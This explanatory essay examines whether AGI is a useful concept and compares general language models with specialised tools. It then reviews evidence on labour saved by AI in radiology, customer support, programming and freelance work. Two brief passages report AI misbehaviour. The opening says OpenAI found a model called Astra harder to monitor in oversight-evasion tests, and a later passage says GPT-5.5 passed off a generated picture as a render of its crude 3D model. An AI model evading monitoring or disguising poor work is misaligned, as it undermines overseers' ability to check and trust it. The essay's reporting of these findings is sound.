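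Capability thresholds have two weaknesses. The first is that they cover only the dangers somebody thought to include. For example, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which no measure of cyber ability would reveal. The second is that the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since the Hugging Face breach, and that its own classification is still the binding one. Independent testers and a legal duty would address this second weakness, as the panel of experts was meant to do for AGI, but the testers would have a much more definite question to answer than the panel.

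### Planning without a trigger

Governments still use broad labels. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can appoint an auditor without knowing whether any of its products is superintelligent, so the vague title does little harm. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, so nobody has to define the term in court.

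A vague concept can be useful in planning for the same reason. A health ministry can prepare for "a severe pandemic" by storing masks and training staff, without saying how many deaths would make a pandemic severe. It needs a number only for decisions such as when to cancel routine operations, and might then use the share of intensive-care beds that are full. A finance ministry could likewise ask what would happen to tax revenue if software could do most office work. It could then choose a few measures to watch, such as wages and vacancies in the occupations most at risk, and decide in advance at what level of each it would act.

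The concept of AGI can also distort plans, as in the argument over American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Narayanan and Kapoor think the restrictions will widen the American lead by no more than a few months. That matters very little if adoption takes decades, but it might matter a great deal if the leading country's AI could rapidly improve itself. An official who assumes that AGI is a finishing line has taken a side in this dispute without examining the evidence on how quickly research is accelerating and how quickly firms can use the results.

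OpenAI's charter still promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to building AGI. Now that Brockman thinks AGI has arrived, it isn't clear when that promise would apply. OpenAI could fix this by replacing AGI with something an outside evaluator could measure, such as how much AI was speeding up the rival's research.

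## Do general models do specific jobs better than tools built for them?

In the case against AGI, general systems and task-specific tools are rivals, and the first premise is that the tools have the better record. A hospital can now try both on the same clinical questions, and a firm can try both on sorting the same documents. The results differ from job to job, partly because a tool can be specialised in its design, training data, size or surrounding software.

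### How predicting text leads to other skills

A language model's first training task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), is narrow. Each step of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training program gives the model a stretch of text and hides what comes next.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
3. The program calculates the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next.
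4. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

Suppose the text is an invoice that reads "3 boxes at £14 each. Total: £" and the next token is "42". The loss is 3.9 if the model gave "42" a probability of 2 per cent, and 0.7 if it gave 50 per cent. Memorising this invoice would reduce the loss on it, but changes that help the model multiply will reduce the loss on many invoices with different prices and quantities. Similarly, a model is better at predicting the star rating after a restaurant review if it can tell whether the customer was pleased. Ordinary text is full of these tasks, so nobody has to set them separately.

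People can then give the model a new job as text to continue. For example, they might give it three complaints, each followed by the right department, then a fourth with the department left blank. The examples show the model what to do without changing its parameters.

Developers extend these abilities by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They also have it attempt mathematics and programming problems many times. A computer checks the answers, and the training makes the steps that led to correct ones more likely. Some habits this encourages, such as checking a result before relying on it, are useful in other subjects too.

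Access to outside software improves a model's performance further. When the model needs a calculation, it writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software runs the calculation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This can make up for a large difference in size. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) cites Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by calling other programs.

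Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete". He thinks that this one task leads to an open-ended set of others. Some people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but he thinks that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Even if he is right, a model that can attempt almost any job may still do a particular one badly, so it has to be tested against specialised tools.

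### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general methods is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method that can use far more computing power.

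Chess was one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. XCON fits the pattern too, since its hand-written rules worked well for years and then became harder and harder to maintain.

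Sutton's lesson is about general methods, which are not the same as general systems. Deep Blue used a general method, search, but could only play chess. Someone who accepts Sutton's whole essay could still build a separate program for every job, as long as each one learned or searched instead of relying on hand-written knowledge.

Language models only partly fit Sutton's argument. They use huge amounts of computing power, but they learn from what people have already written, and he wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is closer to what he had in mind.

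The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had not stopped building in knowledge. For example, image-recognition networks use convolution, a human-designed method that assumes a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. Sutton mentions convolution himself, so the two may disagree mainly about how much built-in knowledge is too much. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the pattern has held for 70 years but asks which problems it holds for. It should be weakest where mistakes have serious consequences or data are scarce, because a program can't learn to handle a rare engine failure from millions of examples if there have only been five.

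The lesson is also less useful to a buyer than to a researcher. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so a factory that needs a fault detector this year may reasonably choose a method that will be outdated in ten years.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) makes a detailed case against generality as a goal. It argues that even people are specialists, who seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, plays poorly compared with ordinary chess programs.

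They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, citing a version that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. A learner that sees the first two digits and predicts that the third will repeat the second is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. A learner that predicts the third will differ from the second is right for the other four. Any other rule for predicting the third digit from the first two would also be right for four of the eight.

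If the digits record whether it rained on three successive days, the first learner will probably do better, since wet days tend to follow wet days. So the theorem implies that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, but not that a general model must lose to a specialist at law or cookery. Those subjects are a tiny, highly patterned part of all possible problems, most of which are random noise that nobody wants to predict. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because their formula gives simple environments more weight instead of counting them all equally.

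The paper's stronger argument is that resources are limited. A system with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computing power can use them all for one task or divide them among many. Training on several tasks can also make a model worse at each if the tasks need conflicting changes to its parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that such training can help when the tasks have something in common, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect will be larger. In practice, general and specialised models also don't have equal resources, because a company that sells one model for thousands of jobs can spend far more on it than the maker of a single tool could.

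They also repeat LeCun's argument that a language model's errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of being a fatal mistake, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. But a model can notice a mistake and correct it, and small errors often don't spoil an answer. METR found that models can complete some tasks that take people a working week, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

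Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful things they can't. Researchers would measure it by how fast it learns. This goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI, so the paper supports the case for dropping the term "AGI" and building many specialised systems, but not the case for modest aims in AI research.

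### Proteins, finance and mathematics

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In the CASP contest, teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with laboratory methods.

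AlphaFold's designers built a good deal of biology into it. It looks up related proteins from other species and compares their sequences. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The network's structure also encourages it to keep the distances between amino acids consistent, much as two sides of a triangle limit the length of the third.

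AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, relied less on comparing related proteins and dropped some of the built-in geometry, yet it could handle more kinds of molecule. This fits a distinction Goldfeder and colleagues draw between the advantage of knowing about a subject and the advantage of concentrating on it. The bitter lesson counts against only the first. They agree with Sutton that designers will need to know less and less about proteins, but they expect a system to keep benefiting from working only on proteins.

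AlphaFold came from a laboratory that was pursuing AGI, and it used attention, a technique that other researchers had developed for machine translation. It is therefore a poor example for critics who want researchers to give up on AGI.

Bloomberg, which sells financial information, specialised its language model BloombergGPT by training it on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model has about 50 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens. The model did significantly better than earlier models on financial tasks.

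GPT-4 came out about two weeks before Bloomberg's paper. By May, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) had compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT on the same public tests. GPT-4 did better on most of them, including questions that required arithmetic on company accounts, while BloombergGPT remained better at picking out the names of people and organisations. This wasn't a fair test of specialised data, because GPT-4 was trained with far more computation. By the usual formula, BloombergGPT's training took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around a hundred times that. Bloomberg's data may have helped a great deal without making up for the difference in scale.

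In mathematics, general models caught up with specialised systems within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold. Both worked from the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems, so its preparation was partly specialised. In September 2026, Astra scored near-perfectly on FrontierMath Tier 4.

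Specialised provers kept an advantage in how easily their proofs can be checked, which the scores don't measure. A system from the company Harmonic also solved five of the six problems in 2025, and it wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have to look for mistakes in a long English proof themselves.

A similar change happened in programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model with a hand-designed procedure for generating many programs and choosing which to submit. This version finished around the middle of the field. In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored high enough for a gold medal on the same problems without any such procedure. Since o3 was also a newer and stronger model, the procedure may still have helped o1, but it was no longer necessary.

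### Two opposite results in medicine

Doctors can now choose between general chatbots and products made for doctors. One of the most popular of these products is OpenEvidence, which Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes as a language model trained on medical literature. It is more specialised than ChatGPT but much more general than a program that reads mammograms.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models scored higher than tools built for clinical use. *Nature Medicine* later published a version of the study, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of its scores. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4 per cent and OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, scored 89.6 per cent.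 On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0 per cent and OpenEvidence 62.6 per cent.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinical questions, did better than general models. Doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

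The two studies tested questions from practising doctors in very different ways.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the doctors' questions came from | An institution's own version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Who judged the answers | 12 doctors at one institution | 149 doctors in 36 US states, matched to questions in their specialty |
| How they judged | Scored each answer separately against a rubric | Chose between two answers, with ties allowed |
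| Which did better | General models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, the questions came from the kind of product that won. Doctors may ask each kind different questions, perhaps because they have learned what each does well. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also disagreed on questions from HealthBench, a test set made by OpenAI. On those questions, Vishwanath and colleagues found general models well ahead, while Feng and colleagues found OpenEvidence 14.1 points ahead on accuracy. The doctors apparently preferred different qualities from those the rubrics rewarded. Length may be one of them, because GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer.

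Each study has weaknesses. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the second study and ran its survey, and only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey. But Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company, planned their analysis in advance, and found that OpenEvidence still led, by a smaller margin, among doctors who didn't use it. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence said the first study was biased and had "irredeemable" errors of method. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer also found fundamental flaws in the first draft, while accepting that its main observation might be broadly correct.

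Neither study measured whether patients did better, and Spichak reports a lack of independent evidence on patient outcomes for either kind of tool. The evidence so far suggests that careful engineering for doctors can make a product they prefer to the best general models, but this advantage depends heavily on the questions and the scoring.

Models that differ from general ones mainly in their medical training have a weaker record. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general models consistently did better than medical ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2 per cent. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* had similar results but warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the medical models were often smaller or older.

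In *PsychiatryBench*, Google's MedGemma, a fairly small medical model, averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 per cent of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but well behind the best of them at planning treatment. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest MedGemma cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model compared. A clinic that only needs scans sorted by urgency might accept slightly lower accuracy at that price, or might pay for a second check on every scan.

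### When a small model is enough

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* extends this argument from medicine to agents. An agent may call a language model hundreds of times during a job, mostly for simple, repetitive tasks such as extracting a date or filling in a form. The paper argues that a model with under about 10 billion parameters can usually do these tasks. Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can record 10,000 to 100,000 examples of the large model doing one kind of task, then train a small model on them in a few hours of computing time.

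Nvidia employees wrote the paper, and Nvidia sells chips for running models of every size. They state that the views are their own, but several of the small models and programs they recommend are Nvidia's. They also acknowledge the main objections to small models. A large model is usually better than a small one of the same generation before any extra training. A firm that runs its own small model also has to pay for staff and equipment, which may stand idle for much of the day, while the provider of a general model can spread those costs over thousands of customers. They concede that "the jury is still out" on which is cheaper overall.

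Small models have other advantages. They respond faster, and some can run on a laptop, so private documents can stay on site. A company that owns its model decides when to change it, whereas the supplier of a rented general model may replace it. Small models are also easier to test. A classifier with twelve categories can give only one of twelve answers, so running it on a few thousand labelled documents will show how often each answer is wrong, which is the kind of test Gebru and Torres ask for.

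Some direct evidence supports small classifiers. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model of 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' requests better than a general model seventy times its size. The comparison was uneven, because the small model had been trained on the hospital's own requests and the general one was given no examples. But a hospital that already has thousands of sorted requests can train a small model the same way.

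An invented example shows how these considerations combine. A firm has to sort a million documents a month, each about 1,000 tokens long. A general model costs £2 per million tokens and misclassifies 3 per cent of documents. A small classifier costs 10p per million tokens and misclassifies 2 per cent, but needs £3,000 of an engineer's time each month for maintenance. Each mistake costs 50p to correct. The firm could also have the classifier sort everything, then send the 100,000 documents with the lowest confidence scores to the general model.

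| Monthly cost | General model | Small classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | £2,000 | £100 | £300 |
| Maintenance | £0 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Correcting mistakes | £15,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Total | £17,000 | £13,100 | £8,300 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that three-quarters of the classifier's 20,000 mistakes are among the documents it classifies with low confidence, and that the general model gets only 5 per cent of those documents wrong. The classifier's other 5,000 mistakes plus 5,000 from the general model make 10,000 in all.

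The cost of mistakes affects the choice between the first two options much more than running costs, which hardly matter even though the classifier is twenty times cheaper to run. If a new general model reduced the error rate to 2 per cent, it would cost £12,000 a month, less than the classifier. If the firm's suppliers redesigned their forms and the classifier's error rate rose to 3 per cent, the classifier would cost £18,100. Below about 435,000 documents a month, the general model is cheaper even with its higher error rate, because the engineer costs the same however few documents there are. The firm would also have to recover the cost of building the classifier, which would take nearly four months if that cost were £15,000.

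### General models that call specialised programs

The combination does best in this example because the two systems make different mistakes. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for agents, with small models handling most of the work and a large one taking the hard cases. A general model can also hand work to specialised programs. A chemist might ask a general model which of twenty proteins a drug is likely to bind to. The model could look up the sequences, send them to AlphaFold, pass the predicted shapes to a program that tests how well the drug fits, and write up the result. The general model replaces the person who used to move files between programs, and the specialised programs do the calculations it would be unreliable at.

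These combinations are a good test of Bender's claim that "AI" is a label for separate systems, each built for its own purpose. She is right about AlphaFold, chess programs and face-matching software. AlphaFold can't play chess, and its success is no evidence that a chatbot understands biology. Her claim applies particularly well to the chemist's assistant, which looks like one knowledgeable machine but is several programs. If the shapes it predicts are accurate, that is mostly because of AlphaFold.

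The claim fails for language models. Bender lists translation and transcription software separately from the models that produce synthetic text, but a single model, with one set of parameters, can now both translate a letter and write one, and some can also transcribe speech. She distinguishes three meanings of "generalisation": success on data that a system has not seen before, one type of algorithm that developers can train separately for different tasks, and an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. A trained model that can do many tasks is more general than the second meaning requires, but it may still learn far less flexibly than people do.

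Bender could reply that good scores on a finite set of tests don't prove that a model can reason, and that someone should explain how it gets its results. That is fair, but whether the model is one system or many is a separate question, which a buyer can investigate by turning off the outside programs one at a time and repeating the test. If the chemist's assistant fails without AlphaFold but can still translate the instructions and plan the steps, the chemist has learned which abilities come from the general model and which come from an outside program.

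## How much labour have AI tools saved?

A tool can do a task well and still save little labour, because the task may be a small part of the job or someone may have to check the result. Researchers have measured savings by timing people on particular tasks, counting what each worker produces in a month, counting the finished products that reach users, and looking at how many people have jobs. A gain on one of these measures need not lead to a gain on the next, though people often quote them as if they were interchangeable.

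### Why savings shrink

Suppose that writing code takes up 30 per cent of a programmer's 40-hour week, or 12 hours, and that a tool makes it twice as fast. She can now do the same work in 34 hours, 28 on everything else and 6 on coding. If she fills the spare time with more of the same mix of work, her output rises by a factor of 40/34, or about 18 per cent. The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

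Speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the job that the tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that share. If the tool wrote the code instantly, the programmer would still have 28 hours of other work, so her output could rise by at most 43 per cent.

The formula holds the other work constant. If the tool's code took two extra hours a week to check, the gain would fall from 18 to 11 per cent. The formula can also understate the gain, because people may use a cheap tool for jobs that nobody would have paid for before.

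### Fewer readings of mammograms

The best evidence of labour saved by a narrow tool comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post reports that the software also highlighted suspicious areas.

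In the trial, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The most it could have saved was 50 per cent, by removing one of the two readings from every mammogram.

The radiologists saved this labour while finding more cancers. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard screening. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis put the rates at 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29 per cent when calculated from the unrounded rates, with no significant rise in false positives.

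Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this 12 per cent fall was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard screening by more than a set margin, and it was not. This is good evidence that the saving was safe, but weaker evidence that AI prevents missed cancers.

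### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

MASAI counted the readings radiologists did, but not how many radiologists were employed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and predicted that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Those ten years have now passed. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* the same year that American radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places and that vacancy rates in the field had never been higher.

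Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. MASAI gives this narrower claim some support, although a radiologist still read every scan in the trial. But his advice was about whether to train radiologists, and the need for them also depends on the rest of their work. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Even if AI cut all of that work by 44 per cent, it would free only about 16 per cent of their time.

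Hospitals also have other uses for the time AI saves. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports that screening programmes are short of radiologists and expect more work, because guidelines now recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies as well. During a shortage, a tool that reduces the number of readings is more likely to shorten the queue than to lead to staff cuts.

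### Customer support with an early language model

An early result for general models came from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who already had it with those who did not. The assistant was based on a version of GPT-3 and suggested replies during text chats with customers, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

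Customer-support agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour with the AI assistant. The least experienced and least skilled resolved about 30 per cent more, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the software was trained on the best agents' conversations and its suggestions spread their methods to the others. Agents who had used the assistant also stayed more productive during outages, so they had apparently learned from it.

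This study measured output per worker in a job with many short, similar conversations, which suit a tool that learns from past examples. The developers had also adapted the model to customer service, so its success is only partly a success for general models.

### Experienced programmers who became slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that measured time per task. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw with even odds decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

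The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40 per cent.

The trial was small, but the programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. This avoids a common problem with counting lines of code, which is that an AI tool can seem to raise productivity just by writing longer programs. The result applies to people who knew their projects very well, worked to high standards and used the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or later models.

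METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both results are consistent with no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.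 Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

People's own estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers' estimates in the first trial had been.

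### More code at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company over 28 months. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

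In early 2025 active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

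The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional pull requests were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

But much of the work moved to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The company relied increasingly on automated review to keep up.

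| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Part of the measured gain may therefore come from checking the code less carefully. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But the study could not detect security flaws or badly organised programs, which might cause no trouble for years.

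The results conflict less with METR's first trial than they seem to. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. METR's programmers worked on mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code and used much weaker models.

### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

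| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Releases rose by just 30 per cent, so it would be misleading to quote the seventeenfold increase in the first row alone as a gain in productivity. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers who had been equally active and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

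They think the gains shrink because people still have to do the later stages. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. If the two have equal weight, a standard model of production with that elasticity gives:

Output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

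C is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage, both set to 1 at the start. If H stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, tripling it by 24 per cent, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 per cent. Code and human effort are given equal weights just for illustration. To get much more from AI, a company would have to free up the reviewers' time or let AI do more of their work.

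Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the most valuable savings.

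The data page for *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of American developers' Python functions, but that this has raised their quarterly output of code by only 3.6 per cent. The share of work that AI produces is therefore a bad guide to how much labour it saves.

### Tests of whole paid jobs

These studies are about people using AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead tests whether an AI agent can complete a freelance project by itself. It includes 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and music. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and about $633. The index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring.

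Human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent.

Even a much better agent might not save money at this success rate. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If the average attempt cost $100, each acceptable result would cost about $633, the same as the average freelancer's fee, and someone would still have to find the failures, which is hard. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce the realistic picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show it. The Center's automated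 judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, almost three times the 6.25 per cent from human judges.

Agents were also no worse at projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder, so it doesn't suit this mix of work. Current models can take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music.

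OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's. The best model in the original paper won or tied a little under half of these comparisons. In an updated set of results, the top model won or tied about 74 per cent.

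Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has since run GDPval tasks on Astra and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra works more efficiently, but the number of turns doesn't measure whether an employer would accept the work.

A model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mainly involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations that a professional might produce in a day, while many projects in the index need 3D models or video. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

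Neither benchmark measures labour saved, only how much labour AI could save if employers gave it this kind of work.

### Have people lost jobs?

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in those occupations had held steady or grown. An August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", nevertheless put employment of the young workers in exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

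The 19 per cent gap is measured relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it isn't the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment grew from 100 to 110 in the less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed ones, the gap would be 19 per cent, but only 11 per cent of the exposed jobs would have gone. Most of the change could also come from companies hiring fewer graduates rather than dismissing workers.

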